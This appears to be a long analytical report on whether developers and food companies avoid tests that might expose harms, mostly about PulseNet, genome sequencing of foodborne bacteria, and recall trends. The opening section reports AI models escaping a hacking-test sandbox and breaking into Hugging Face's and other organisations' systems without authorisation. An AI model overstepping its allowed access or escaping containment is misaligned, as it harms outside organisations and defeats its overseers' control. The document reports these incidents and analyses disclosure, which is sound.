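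The best-known case of a developer disclosing bad news from its own tests is OpenAI's account of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack, and it had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The models got out of the closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face contained the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models had broken in, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

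OpenAI disclosed more details under pressure. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding a fuller explanation, and OpenAI promised a technical report after a review with outside advisers. By the end of the month, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026), OpenAI had found that the incident affected more outside organisations than it had first reported. Some experts told Fortune (2026) they doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards for models in wide internal use.

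OpenAI clearly wanted to know how dangerous these models were, since it had set up the test to bring out their full ability. Its disclosure is weaker evidence of openness, because Hugging Face had already gone public and reported the intrusion to the police, and OpenAI risked exposure if it stayed silent.

Anthropic was much less likely than OpenAI to be caught. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, and on 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Two of the three organisations had not noticed. *The Courtesy Regime*, an essay on these events, argues that no law required either company to disclose anything. It also largely accepts the cynical view that such disclosures are good marketing because they advertise the models' capabilities.

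However, Anthropic did not search its records until OpenAI's announcement, though the earliest incident had been in them since April. An outside partner had misconfigured the test environments, so Anthropic may have had no reason to suspect a problem. Still, a company can miss a danger by not reading the results of tests it has already run.

By early August, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral and the main Chinese developers had disclosed no comparable incidents. They may have had none, or they may not have checked. At least one developer probably had something to disclose. OpenAI mentioned that a British government evaluation had recorded 19 unauthorised actions by AI models, 17 of which involved models from another developer, which OpenAI did not name.

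### How strong the premise is

The claim that developers avoid testing is weakest for tests of hacking and weapons risks at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three run these tests on each major model and have published results that brought them extra costs or bad publicity. Meta now does much the same, though its record is shorter.

The claim that developers avoid testing is more plausible for dangers that are expensive to test for or hard for outsiders to see. Large trials with human participants are slow, and a developer that skips one can point to cheaper tests. Few outsiders know when a developer's staff start using a new model, so the developer risks little by testing it late. Manipulation is a less certain case. OpenAI and Meta may have left it out only because they consider other dangers more serious.

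DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral best fit the claim that developers avoid testing, since they reported no tests for any of the five dangers. Those of them that release open-weight models have less to fear from lawsuits. But these companies may also believe their models are too weak to be dangerous, or may test without publishing. xAI is an intermediate case because it published a few tests but no detailed account of how it checked Grok 4 before release.

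None of these cases includes a memo or witness showing that a developer cancelled a test because it feared the result. The evidence shows that developers test unevenly and disclose selectively, but it rarely shows why.

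## How did public laboratories come to find contaminated food?

Someone with food poisoning can rarely tell which meal caused it, and a doctor who sees one patient doesn't know who else ate the same food. This used to protect American companies that sold contaminated food, especially when the people affected lived in different states. Such a company faced a low *a*, which in the earlier worked example is the chance that someone traces a harm to its source. Since the 1990s, public laboratories have raised that chance for illnesses caused by bacteria in food.

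### Jack in the Box and PulseNet

In 1993, hamburgers from the fast-food chain Jack in the Box made more than 700 people ill with *E. coli* O157:H7, a strain of gut bacteria that can cause kidney failure. Four of them died. According to Krisberg (2016), linking the cases took 39 days, and until then nobody had a reason to stop selling the hamburgers.

Three years later, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, set up PulseNet with several state health departments. PulseNet's laboratories all analyse bacteria from patients by the same method and put the results in a shared database, so a laboratory in Ohio can discover that its patient has the same strain as a patient in Texas. The network started with 10 laboratories and covered only *E. coli* O157:H7, as Swaminathan, Barrett and colleagues recount in *PulseNet* (2001). By 2001 it had 48 state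 and local laboratories, plus those of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Department of Agriculture, and it also covered *Salmonella*, *Listeria* and *Shigella*.

The network now includes 83 American laboratories. CDC's *About Whole Genome Sequencing* says that identifying an outbreak took up to 39 days before PulseNet and takes about 16 days now. But the Jack in the Box investigation also took 39 days, so this seems to compare one notoriously slow case with a typical recent one. The gain for an average outbreak was probably smaller.

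### From a patient to a product

A trace starts when someone is ill enough to see a doctor, who sends a stool sample to a clinical laboratory. The laboratory identifies the bacteria for the doctor and usually sends a culture to a public laboratory, as Carleton and Gerner-Smidt explain in *Whole-Genome Sequencing Is Taking over Foodborne Disease Surveillance* (2016). The public laboratory then has an isolate, a sample of one strain of bacteria grown from a patient, a food or a factory surface. Its staff record the DNA pattern, or fingerprint, and upload it to the national database with some facts about the patient, but not the patient's name.

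Microbiologists at the CDC and in the states search the database for clusters, which are groups of matching isolates that are unlikely to be a coincidence. They might notice that a region has more matches than it had at the same time in past years, or that a fingerprint never seen before has turned up several times in a month. Food Safety News' *Researchers say PulseNet reaches far beyond outbreak control* (2016) reports about 1,750 clusters a year, 250 of which involve more than one state.

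A cluster suggests that people ate the same contaminated food but doesn't show which food. To find out, epidemiologists interview the patients and look for something that many of them ate. For *Listeria*, which is rare but often fatal, officials don't wait for a cluster. They interview each patient as soon as possible after diagnosis, using a standard list of questions about food, according to CDC's *Listeria and Whole Genome Sequencing*. Other laboratories collect bacteria from foods and factories, and a match with the patients' bacteria can confirm what the interviews suggest.

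In August 2012, PulseNet reported 14 people with matching isolates of *Salmonella* Bredeney. Laboratories normally uploaded only five to eight examples of that pattern a year. Investigators traced the infections to peanut products from Sunland, a company in New Mexico, and eventually counted 41 cases, according to MacDonald, Julian and colleagues (2013), in *Salmonella Bredeney Infections Linked to a Brand of Peanut Butter*.

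The search in such a case begins with evidence from patients, so a company can't prevent it by declining to test its food. Whatever Sunland decided about testing its peanut butter for *Salmonella*, a customer's doctor could still order a stool test.

However, this evidence exists only after people fall ill, and most of them never enter the database. *An economic evaluation of the Whole Genome Sequencing source tracking program* (Brown, Allard and colleagues, 2021) uses an estimate that about 29 people fall ill with *Salmonella* for every case that officials record. An outbreak that sickens 30 people may therefore produce a single isolate and no cluster. The method also works only if the harm leaves behind something to match, so it would not help with a food additive that slowly raised the risk of cancer.

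### Fingerprints from gels

For its first two decades, PulseNet relied on pulsed-field gel electrophoresis. A technician uses an enzyme to cut the bacteria's DNA wherever a particular short sequence occurs, which usually produces 10 to 30 large pieces. The technician then places the pieces in a slab of gel and applies an electric field that keeps changing direction. Smaller pieces travel further, which creates a pattern of bands that looks like a barcode. Isolates with the same bands probably belong to the same strain.

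This method was cheap enough for routine use and worked on almost any bacteria, but it could mislead investigators. Most mutations don't affect where the enzyme cuts, so distantly related isolates can have identical bands, while a single mutation at a cutting site can give close relatives different bands.

Both errors occurred in a 2014 *Listeria* outbreak that investigators traced to caramel apples. Carleton and Gerner-Smidt show that some isolates with the same bands as the outbreak strain were unrelated to the outbreak and differed from that strain in 114 genes. Two groups of isolates with different bands had come from the same source. Investigators who relied on the gels alone might have interviewed the wrong patients and treated one outbreak as two.

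### Reading the whole genome

Whole genome sequencing means reading nearly all the DNA of an isolate. A machine reads short, random fragments of the DNA many times over, and software joins them where they overlap. Analysts can then compare two isolates letter by letter or gene by gene. By the late 2010s, a laboratory could sequence a bacterial genome within days for a few hundred dollars.

Bacteria mutate as they multiply, so isolates from the same outbreak are rarely identical. *Use of Whole-Genome Sequencing for Food Safety and Public Health* (Brown, Dessai and colleagues, 2019) gives the rough guidelines that federal agencies use. Isolates with up to about 20 genetic differences probably share a recent ancestor, and those with more than 50 to 100 often come from different sources. Anything in between is hard to interpret. A strain that has lived in a factory for years can build up that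 many differences, as happened in a *Listeria* outbreak from ice cream.

Even a perfect DNA match doesn't prove that a particular company caused an illness. Researchers once found indistinguishable *Listeria* in delicatessens in several states but could find no link between the shops. The bacteria may have come from a shared supplier that nobody identified. So before acting against a company, the FDA and the Department of Agriculture also consider what patients ate, how the food reached them and what inspectors found at the factory.

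In September 2013, the CDC, the FDA, the Department of Agriculture and their partners began sequencing every *Listeria* isolate they received. *Listeria* was a good choice for a trial because it has a small genome and causes several serious outbreaks a year. PulseNet then moved in stages to sequencing and finished in 2019.

| | Before sequencing | With sequencing |
|---|---|---|
| US *Listeria* outbreaks solved in a year | 2 | 5 in the first year, 9 in the second |
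| US *Listeria* outbreaks found across several states | Fewer than 10 a year | More than 10 a year |
| Size of most of those outbreaks | More than 10 cases | Fewer than 10 cases |
| *Salmonella* Enteritidis outbreaks found in Canada | Fewer than 20 a year | More than 100 in 2017 |

The numbers of solved outbreaks come from *Implementation of Nationwide Real-time Whole-genome Sequencing to Enhance Listeriosis Outbreak Detection* (2016), which also reports that officials detected more clusters. The rise from 2 to 5 solved outbreaks could be partly due to chance, since there is only one earlier year for comparison. But *Retrospective Analysis of Historical Listeria monocytogenes Clinical Isolates, New York, USA, 2000–2021* describes a lasting change in the number and size of outbreaks, and reports that many of those found since 2013 lasted more than a year. A gel was unlikely to connect a few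 patients who fell ill so far apart in time.

Detected outbreaks are smaller partly because officials now find small ones they would once have missed, so faster intervention can't explain the whole change. When a gel matched a food isolate to only two or three patients, investigators seldom pursued it because most such matches were false. Sequencing made these matches worth following up, and in 2014 investigators traced a *Listeria* outbreak with just two confirmed cases to stone fruit.

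Sequencing can also reduce the number of outbreaks recorded by showing that some suspected outbreaks are false. Canada's public health agency found fewer *Listeria* outbreaks in its first year of sequencing, according to *Economic evaluation of whole genome sequencing for pathogen identification and surveillance*, because its staff had been investigating false outbreaks based on gel results. The added precision also helps companies, because officials are less likely to suspect the wrong one.

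### A database of food and factories

Laboratories can detect an outbreak by matching isolates from different patients, but to trace it to a factory they also need a large collection of isolates from foods and factories. In 2013 the FDA founded GenomeTrakr, a network of laboratories that sequence such isolates and put the results in a public database at the National Institutes of Health. By 2022 the database held data on more than 752,000 isolates and was growing by over 13,000 a month, according to *The power, potential, benefits, and challenges of implementing high-throughput sequencing* (Imanian, Donaghy and colleagues, 2022).

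PulseNet's old database of gel patterns was open only to its members. PulseNet now sends its raw sequences to the same public database, though it keeps more detailed patient information private. This openness helped in March 2021, when Tennessee's health department noticed two closely related isolates of *Salmonella* Duisburg from patients who had eaten the same brand of cashew brie, a vegan cheese, at the same restaurant. The department searched the public database and found three more matches, two in California and one in Florida, as Lewis, Vasser and colleagues report in *Multistate, Multiserotype Outbreak of Salmonella Infections Linked to Cashew Brie* (2023). A mistake in the restaurant's kitchen could have explained the first two cases, but it couldn't easily explain the matches in other states.

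### The nSpired nut butter outbreak

In 2014 investigators worked in the opposite direction, from a factory to its customers. During routine inspections in February and July, FDA inspectors took samples from surfaces in the nSpired Natural Foods factory in Ashland, Oregon, which made peanut and almond butter. The FDA's laboratories found *Salmonella* Braenderup in the samples. The FDA recorded the bacteria's gel patterns and sequenced their DNA.

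The same strain had already made people ill. Food Safety News' *CDC issues final update on nut butter Salmonella outbreak* (2014) lists six patients, aged two to 83, in Connecticut, Iowa, New Mexico, Tennessee and Texas. They fell ill between 20 January and 16 May. At least one needed hospital treatment, and nobody died.

It's hard to see how anyone would have connected these people without DNA. They were spread over five states and four months, and at most one state can have had more than one case. Interviews might not have revealed the link either, because two patients could have eaten from the same batch and named different products. nSpired's factory supplied several brands, including Arrowhead Mills and MaraNatha, and made almond butters that Whole Foods, Trader Joe's, Safeway and Kroger sold under their own names, according to Food Safety News' *FDA inspectors find Salmonella safety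 issues at Oregon nut butter plant* (2014).

nSpired recalled certain lots on 19 August. By then it was seven months since the first known patient had fallen ill and three months since the last. The recall could still prevent illness because nut butter keeps for a long time, and the CDC warned that people might have jars at home. But the six known patients gained nothing from it.

The case also shows why a government's power to inspect matters. The patients' isolates alone might have revealed an outbreak, but officials linked it to nSpired using samples from the factory, which they could obtain without the company having to test anything.

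### What the networks are worth

Robert Scharff of Ohio State University and his colleagues published the main economic evaluation of PulseNet in 2016, with funding from the CDC. States had joined the network at different times and contributed different amounts of data. If PulseNet prevents illness, reported illness should have fallen further in the states that participated more, and Ohio State University reports that it did.

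This design deals well with national changes. A new federal rule on meat applies to every state at once, so it can't easily explain why illness fell further in some states. Other differences between states are harder to rule out, since a state that pays for more laboratory work may also pay for more restaurant inspections. An error in the other direction is also likely. If a Minnesota laboratory finds contamination in a national company's food and the company cleans up its factory, people in every state benefit, and a comparison between states misses most of that benefit.

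Using data from 1994 to 2009, Scharff and his colleagues estimated that PulseNet prevents about 276,000 illnesses a year, nearly all from *Salmonella*. They valued this at $507 million in medical costs and lost work. FoodNavigator's *More than 270,000 illnesses avoided annually, claims PulseNet analysis* (2016) explains that these estimates come from a "process change" model, which covers what industry and government do with better information and stronger incentives. A separate "recall" model, which covers the illnesses officials prevent by getting contaminated food off the shelves sooner, added only about $37 million.

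More than nine-tenths of the estimated benefit therefore comes from changes in behaviour rather than from faster recalls. If that is right, the threat of being traced brings far more benefit than the recalls themselves. But the estimate combines improvements in farms, factories and slaughterhouses with better decisions by officials and consumers, so it doesn't establish how much companies changed.

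PulseNet's benefits are large compared with its cost. Food Safety News puts the cost at $7.3 million a year, while Ribot, Freeman and colleagues (2019), in *PulseNet*, put it at $10 million to $15 million. The benefits would be well above either figure even if Scharff and his colleagues had overestimated them tenfold.

Brown, Allard and colleagues at the FDA evaluated the newer sequencing programme. They counted the illnesses from each of 22 causes in outbreaks that the FDA investigated from 1999 to 2019. Of these causes, laboratories had sequenced only *Salmonella*, *Listeria* and *E. coli* in large numbers. The researchers examined whether illnesses from those three fell, compared with the other 19, as the number of sequenced isolates grew.

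In a simple comparison, each additional 1,000 isolates sequenced was associated with about 7 more recorded illnesses. That isn't surprising, because laboratories chose to sequence bacteria that cause many outbreaks. Once the researchers adjusted for the usual level of illness from each cause, the year and the types of food involved, each additional 1,000 isolates was associated with about 6 fewer illnesses.

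They also adjusted for the Food Safety Modernization Act, a 2011 law whose rules took effect in the same years as sequencing. The adjustment hardly changed the result, but it's a weak check because it assumes that the law affected all 22 causes equally. If the new rules reduced *Salmonella* and *Listeria* more than, say, viruses in shellfish, the estimated effect of sequencing would include some of the law's effect.

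To turn illnesses into money, the researchers multiplied four numbers. For *Listeria* in 2019, they had about 15,000 isolates, and 6.09 fewer illnesses for every 1,000 isolates gives 91 recorded illnesses prevented. They multiplied this by 2.31 to allow for cases that officials never record, and by about $1.66 million for the average cost of a case, including deaths:

15 × 6.09 × 2.31 × $1.66 million ≈ $350 million.

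The same calculation for all three bacteria gives $497 million for 2019, with a range of $189 million to $836 million. Without the allowance for unrecorded cases, the total is $156 million, with a range of $59 million to $265 million. The researchers think the true figure is probably between the two totals. Even the lowest estimate, $59 million, is well above the programme's cost of about $22 million a year.

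These ranges leave out the uncertainty about how many *Listeria* illnesses sequencing prevents. About 70% of the estimated benefit comes from preventing 210 *Listeria* illnesses, but the researchers didn't have enough data to measure the effect on *Listeria* separately. They assumed that sequencing 1,000 *Listeria* isolates prevents as many recorded illnesses as sequencing 1,000 isolates of *Salmonella*, a far more common infection. If *Listeria* sequencing prevented only a fifth as many illnesses as assumed, the main estimate would fall from $497 million to about $218 million.

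Both evaluations put the networks' benefits at roughly half a billion dollars a year, but they don't confirm each other because they reach that total differently. Scharff and his colleagues attributed nearly all the prevented illness to *Salmonella* and put no dollar value on premature deaths. The FDA researchers got most of their total from *Listeria*, which is so expensive because it kills people. Together the studies are good evidence that the networks are worth their modest cost, but much weaker evidence for any particular figure.

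### What the system needs

Many clinical laboratories now use rapid tests that detect bacteria directly in a stool sample. Patients can get a result in hours instead of days, but these tests don't grow the bacteria, so they leave no isolate to sequence. Many public laboratories therefore grow a culture from the leftover sample. Ribot and colleagues warn that this has greatly increased the laboratories' workload, and that PulseNet would struggle to detect scattered outbreaks if the supply of isolates shrank. Researchers are working on ways to read the bacteria's DNA straight from stool, where it is mixed with DNA from the patient and from harmless bacteria.

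Doctors and patients want a quicker answer, and no company is trying to avoid detection here. An isolate mostly benefits strangers who might otherwise eat the same food. So although the system doesn't rely on companies' cooperation, it still relies on that of doctors and patients, who have little to gain from providing isolates.

The laboratories also need steady public money, and they have sometimes had to rely on funds meant for other programmes. Much of the money that enabled every state to sequence came from a federal effort against antibiotic resistance, which began paying for *Salmonella* sequencing in 2016. PulseNet's staff realised that they could use the same sequences to find outbreaks, but this left food safety dependent on a budget that Congress had approved for another purpose.

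Sharing data across borders is harder still. Nadon, Van Walle and colleagues (2017) argue in *PulseNet International* that laboratories should ideally publish their sequences as they produce them, but note that data protection rules make this difficult in some countries. An exporter may therefore be harder to trace when its food makes people ill abroad.

In March 2025, the US Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would eliminate about 2,400 jobs at the CDC and 3,500 at the FDA. It said it would spare food inspectors, but their samples are of little use without people to sequence the bacteria and interview patients.

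In July 2025 the CDC also narrowed FoodNet, a programme that measures how common foodborne infections are. FoodNet covers ten sites with about 15% of the US population, and it typically cost less than $7 million a year, according to *Foodborne Diseases Active Surveillance Network*. Its sites used to be required to track eight kinds of infection, but now must track only *Salmonella* and the *E. coli* strains that produce Shiga toxin, such as the one in the Jack in the Box hamburgers.

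PulseNet can still match *Listeria* isolates and trace them to a factory without FoodNet. But FoodNet actively seeks out cases in the same places every year, so it is a better guide to whether an infection is becoming rarer. Most of the estimated benefit of sequencing comes from preventing *Listeria* illnesses, and it will be harder to check whether sequencing prevents them now that FoodNet no longer requires its sites to track *Listeria*.

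## Did food companies test more or less once they could be traced?

Being easier to trace gives a food company a reason to test more and a reason to test less. It is more likely to have to pay for contamination it misses, so it gains more from finding the problem first. But if it finds bacteria and fails to get rid of them, its own test records are now stronger evidence against it.

So we can't work out from theory alone whether PulseNet and sequencing made companies test more. Companies publish little about their own testing, and most of the evidence comes from lawyers, journalists and small surveys.

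### Why a factory swab became riskier

Harmful bacteria are common in food factories, and companies look for them by swabbing drains, floors and equipment. According to Scientific American's *FDA Wants Food Makers to Hand over Their Contaminated Samples*, a company that finds bacteria in the building but not in its food generally has to clean up but doesn't have to recall anything.

Sequencing can match bacteria from one of those swabs to bacteria from a patient who falls ill years later. Wiedmann and Neumann (2026), in *Whole Genome Sequencing for Food Safety*, estimate that a strain typically gains 0.5 to 2 genetic differences a year. After ten years in a factory, it would differ from its ancestor in about 5 to 20 places, and federal agencies treat bacteria that similar as probably related. In a dry factory, where bacteria hardly multiply, a match could remain possible for even longer.

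Outbreaks can last for years too. In 2025 officials traced *Listeria* infections to frozen nutritional shakes sold to healthcare facilities. The shakes had made 42 people ill, 14 of whom died. The recall came more than six years after the first illness (Henderson, 2026, *Report Raises Concerns About U.S. Food Recall Timeliness, Transparency in 2025*). Any matching *Listeria* that factory staff found and kept during those years could have become evidence.

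When government inspectors find bacteria, the genetic sequence goes into a public database permanently. Sequences from a company's own samples are added only if the company shares them, but inspectors may see its records and a court can order it to produce them. Wiedmann and Neumann give the hypothetical example of an apple packer that finds *Listeria* two or three times every autumn and cleans up each time. If the packer starts sequencing, it may learn that the same strain has come back to the same places for two seasons. It can then replace the equipment where the strain lives.

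But an inspector who sees those results may decide that the cleaning never worked. The law lets regulators treat food as unfit for sale because of the conditions in which a company made it, even if no food tested positive and nobody fell ill. The packer might have to recall a whole season's fruit and could go bankrupt. Without sequencing, its records would show only scattered positives, each followed by a clean-up.

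The added risk therefore comes mostly from sequencing the bacteria rather than from swabbing for them. A company can still look for *Listeria* and clean it up without learning whether it keeps finding the same strain.

### What lawyers advise

In June 2026 Bill Marler, a lawyer who has sued food companies for more than thirty years, wrote in Food Safety News' *Publisher's Platform* that some defence lawyers quietly tell clients to test less, because "what you don't know can't be subpoenaed". This is weak evidence of how common the advice is, because he names no lawyers or clients and makes his living by suing such companies.

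Marler thinks the advice is bad even for the companies. A company that finds a strain and removes it has a record of acting responsibly. One that never looked will have to explain its choice to a jury, and he expects jurors to see it as wilful blindness. He adds that sequencing can clear a company by proving that the strain in its factory isn't the one that made people ill.

Stevens (2023), a lawyer for the industry, describes the same fear more mildly in *Whole genome sequencing could become a whole can of worms*. He writes that all honest food safety professionals would want to use new tools that help them find and remove bacteria. But he asks whether regulators would punish a company that tried and failed to clear a strain out of old equipment, and whether a match with a patient would oblige it to halt production. He doesn't tell companies to avoid sequencing, but he wants clear rules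 and some legal protection first.

Wiedmann and Neumann suggest that a company can learn the answer without creating evidence against itself by having its lawyers direct the sequencing, since the results may then count as confidential communication between lawyer and client. Some companies already do this. The practice gives them less reason to stay ignorant, but makes it harder for anyone else to find out what they learned.

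### What companies say they do

The FDA had trouble getting companies to share isolates from the start. Early in the agency's sequencing programme, FDA microbiologist Ruth Timme spoke to 10 to 15 companies in a year about the benefits, and told Reuters that persuading them was "not something that we've solved yet". Officials hoped that anonymity would help. Through VoluntaryNet, a University of Georgia programme, companies could submit isolates anonymously and get a warning if one of their strains began making people ill. Several companies agreed in principle to supply samples. A company that refused to share isolates may still have been testing, since it would have isolates to withhold only if it had looked for them.

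In a survey before a 2019 workshop, 15 of 18 companies said they had used sequencing, according to Food Safety Magazine. Few sequenced every isolate. Most used sequencing when cheaper methods couldn't settle a question, such as whether a positive result came from the factory or a laboratory mix-up. In a follow-up survey in 2024, 14 of 18 companies used sequencing, as Klijn, Maillet and colleagues report in *A Food Industry Perspective on The Benefits and Barriers of WGS*. The difference isn't good evidence of a decline, because six of the companies in the second survey had not been at the workshop.

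Legal uncertainty was one of the main obstacles in both surveys. In 2024 only 19% of respondents said regulatory implications would not affect their use of sequencing to track bacteria. Even these companies were probably keener on sequencing than most. Several others had declined to take part in 2019. Klijn and colleagues, some of whom work for Nestlé, Mars and Cargill, warn that their respondents don't represent the whole industry.

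Wiedmann and Neumann interviewed companies across the food supply chain and concluded that routine whole-genome sequencing (WGS) is extremely rare. One multinational told them that if the legal risks could be set aside, "the entire industry would use WGS routinely". That is hard to believe, because sequencing often takes more than a week, which is too slow for deciding whether to ship fresh food, and many companies have nobody who can interpret the results. A company that wants legal protection also has a reason to say that legal risk is the only obstacle. SSAFE, a food industry group, paid for the review, and both authors run consulting firms.

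The proposed protection is a safe harbour, a promise that officials and courts won't use a company's own sequences against it. It is modelled on American aviation, where pilots and controllers can report safety problems to a system run by NASA. The aviation regulator doesn't use these reports to punish them, except in cases of crimes or accidents. It waives penalties only for inadvertent violations reported within ten days. A food version with similar limits would encourage companies to test. Without those limits, it could protect a company that found a dangerous strain and did nothing.

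This evidence suggests that fear of being traced discourages companies from learning which strains they have, and even more from sharing them. It doesn't show that they take fewer swabs, because both surveys were about sequencing.

### Grinders who agreed not to test

The beef trade offers a clearer case, from before sequencing, of companies avoiding tests because someone might trace the result. A hamburger often contains trimmings from several slaughterhouses. If the grinding company tests each delivery before mixing, it can trace a positive result to one supplier, but after grinding the contamination may have come from any of them.

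Officials at two large grinding companies told the New York Times that many big slaughterhouses would sell only to grinders who had an unwritten agreement not to test their deliveries for *E. coli* O157:H7 (Moss, October 2009, *Trail of E. Coli Shows Flaws in Ground Beef Inspection System*). One of the companies, American Foodservice, ground 365 million pounds of hamburger a year. Its food safety officer, Timothy Biela, said it had stopped testing trimmings a decade earlier because slaughterhouses would not sell to it otherwise. If he found *E. coli*, he said, he would have to report it, and "the government will trace it back to them [the slaughterhouses]".

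Cargill, a much larger company, also tested only after grinding. In May 2007 it found *E. coli* in finished hamburger but couldn't tell which supplier the contaminated meat had come from. Officials later linked a batch of hamburgers Cargill made that August to an outbreak that sickened an estimated 940 people.

After that outbreak, the Department of Agriculture surveyed more than 2,000 plants. Half of the grinders did not test their finished beef, and only 6% tested incoming ingredients at least four times a year. The survey doesn't show how many had agreed with a supplier not to test. Some had probably decided not to pay to repeat tests that the slaughterhouse had already run. Tyson, one of the biggest suppliers, gave this explanation itself and denied that it could forbid grinders to test.

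But the slaughterhouses' own tests were an unreliable substitute. Dennis Johnson, a lobbyist for the largest meat processors, told officials that slaughterhouses with aggressive testing found *E. coli* in as much as 1% to 2% of their trimmings. Some slaughterhouses implicated in outbreaks had found none.

The slaughterhouses stood to lose if their customers ran tests, so they used their bargaining power to prevent them. The government could have ended these deals by requiring grinders to test their ingredients. It recommended testing instead, and retreated further when the industry objected that small processors couldn't afford it.

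### Companies that tested more

Costco, by contrast, began testing trimmings before grinding after its hamburger made a woman ill in 1998 and led to a recall. Its food safety director told the Times that Tyson refused to supply the company because of the tests. After the article appeared, Tyson agreed to sell to Costco without restricting the tests, according to Food Safety News' *Costco will be able to buy and test Tyson trim* (2009). The contamination in 1998 may have come from a supplier, so Costco had good reason to insist on testing.

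Other buyers have caught contamination before anyone traced an illness to it. *Trends in Food Recalls* (Page, 2018) describes two cases. In March 2009 a customer's routine tests found *Salmonella* in pistachios from Setton, the second-largest American producer, which recalled over a million pounds. In February 2010 another customer's tests found *Salmonella* in a flavour enhancer made by Basic Food Flavors. Because many other companies had used these ingredients, the two discoveries led to more than 180 further recalls. Restaurants and grocers also increasingly required their suppliers to hire outside auditors, a practice researchers have linked to more testing.

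These buyers tested what their suppliers sold them, which the slaughterhouses had stopped grinders from doing. The difference may depend on whether the buyer or the supplier can more easily find another trading partner. A nut processor might lose customers if it refused to let them test, whereas a grinder that insisted on testing might run out of beef.

Sequencing has also cleared companies of false accusations. Wiedmann and Neumann cite the recall of an American farm's green onions, which ended after Canadian officials found that a laboratory error had caused it. They suggest that a company can use its own sequences to defend itself in the same way. This is possible only if the company tested before the accusation or still has its isolates.

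### A company that knew

Peanut Corporation of America shows that testing doesn't help if a company ignores the results. It shipped peanut products even though its own tests had found *Salmonella*. Officials traced the outbreak to the company in January 2009, and the known toll eventually reached 714 illnesses and nine deaths. In 2015 a court sentenced its former owner to 28 years in prison for knowingly shipping contaminated peanut butter, which Page calls the harshest criminal sentence ever imposed in a food safety case.

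The length of the sentence reflects what the owner knew. American courts can also convict a food executive who didn't know about contamination but was in a position to prevent it, though only of a misdemeanour. Because ignorance greatly reduces the punishment, a cynical executive has a reason not to test.

### The European rule on isolates

The European Union now requires food companies to hand over bacteria they have found if officials suspect a link to an outbreak. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/179* (2025), which was signed on 31 January 2025 and has applied since 23 August 2026, companies must provide the isolates on request, along with any sequencing results they already have. The rule covers *Salmonella*, *Listeria*, *E. coli* and two species of *Campylobacter*.

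The European Commission's *Whole genome sequencing within the frame of foodborne outbreak investigations* (2025) explains that a company doesn't have to sequence anything. But a company gains little by leaving its isolates unsequenced, because an official laboratory can sequence them during an outbreak. In that respect, the rule weakens a company's incentive to avoid finding out what sequencing would show.

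The duty may strengthen another reason not to test, because it applies only to isolates that a company has. A company that takes few swabs, or throws its isolates away, has less to hand over. Polinsky and Shavell's model predicts this kind of response when the law requires disclosure but not testing. The effect should be smaller here than in their model, since officials must also take their own samples in an outbreak whenever they can. Companies also seem to find the rule tolerable. All 18 in the 2024 survey agreed that agencies should ask for isolates or sequences only in a defined outbreak, which is roughly what the rule provides. By December 2026 the rule had applied for little more than three months, too short a time to show any change in testing.

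### Recalls since 2004

More testing should lead to more recalls, at least at first, because companies find contamination in food that they would once have shipped. Page counted 4,900 US food recalls between 2004 and 2013 in FDA and Department of Agriculture records. The yearly total rose from 347 in 2004 to a peak of 957 in 2009, and had fallen to 524 by 2013.

| Cause | Average recalls a year, 2004–2008 | Average recalls a year, 2009–2013 |
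|---|---|---|
| *Salmonella* | 36 | 225 |
| *Listeria* | 37 | 63 |
| *E. coli* that produce Shiga toxin | 14 | 16 |
| Undeclared allergens | 91 | 178 |
| Foreign material, such as plastic or metal | 17 | 34 |
| All causes | 304 | 676 |

A few contaminated ingredients explain much of the jump in *Salmonella* recalls. Peanut Corporation's products were in so many biscuits, sweets and ice creams that its contamination led to over 400 separate recalls, enough to distort the national count. Without those recalls and the ones for pistachios and the flavour enhancer, the average for 2009 to 2013 would be about 560 a year instead of 676, which is still well above 304.

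The same spike raises the average growth rate that Page reports for recalls, which is 18% a year, compared with 1.4% for spending on food. The tripling of recalls in 2009 accounts for more than all of that average, because the other years' changes combined were negative. If recalls had grown steadily from the 2004 figure to the 2013 figure, the rate would have been about 5% a year. Recalls still grew faster than spending on food, but by much less than the average suggests.

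Page doubts that food became more dangerous, because illness from the main foodborne bacteria neither rose nor fell between 1996 and 2013. Better detection is a likelier explanation, because tests became faster and more sensitive. Inspections may have contributed too. The FDA tended to oversee more recalls in years when it inspected more factories, but the correlation was 0.5 over only ten years, which could easily be due to chance. The share of factories that the FDA inspected also fell, from 29% to 20%.

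New rules can increase recalls even if the food and manufacturers' testing stay the same. Since 2006, American law has required labels to list major allergens, so a biscuit can now be recalled because its label fails to mention milk. Allergen recalls nearly doubled between the two halves of Page's study. They jumped again in 2023, when labels had to start listing sesame, and made up half of all recall announcements, according to Food Safety Magazine.

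### Recalls since sequencing

Page's study ends in the year that routine sequencing began, and later counts use different methods. The Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), a consumer organisation, counts public announcements. Stevens (2026) compares the combined recalls of the FDA and the Department of Agriculture. Just Food (2026) reports the recall-management firm Sedgwick's count of FDA recalls.

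| Who counted | What they counted | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIRG | Announcements by both agencies | 296 | 320 |
| Stevens | Recalls overseen by both agencies | 513 | 567 |
| Sedgwick | FDA recalls only | About 495 | 571 |

Sedgwick's figure for one agency is higher than Stevens' figure for two, so the counts can only be compared roughly. All three counts rose in 2025. PIRG's had fallen from 313 to 296 in 2024, according to Scientific American (2025). PolitiFact (2026) found in August 2026 that the year's recalls were on pace with recent years.

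Stevens' count is the closest to Page's in method, because both combine the two agencies and neither is limited to press releases. If they are comparable, total recalls went from 524 in 2013 to 513 in 2024 and 567 in 2025. Sequencing helped officials find many more outbreaks in this period, but it didn't lead to a lasting surge in recalls.

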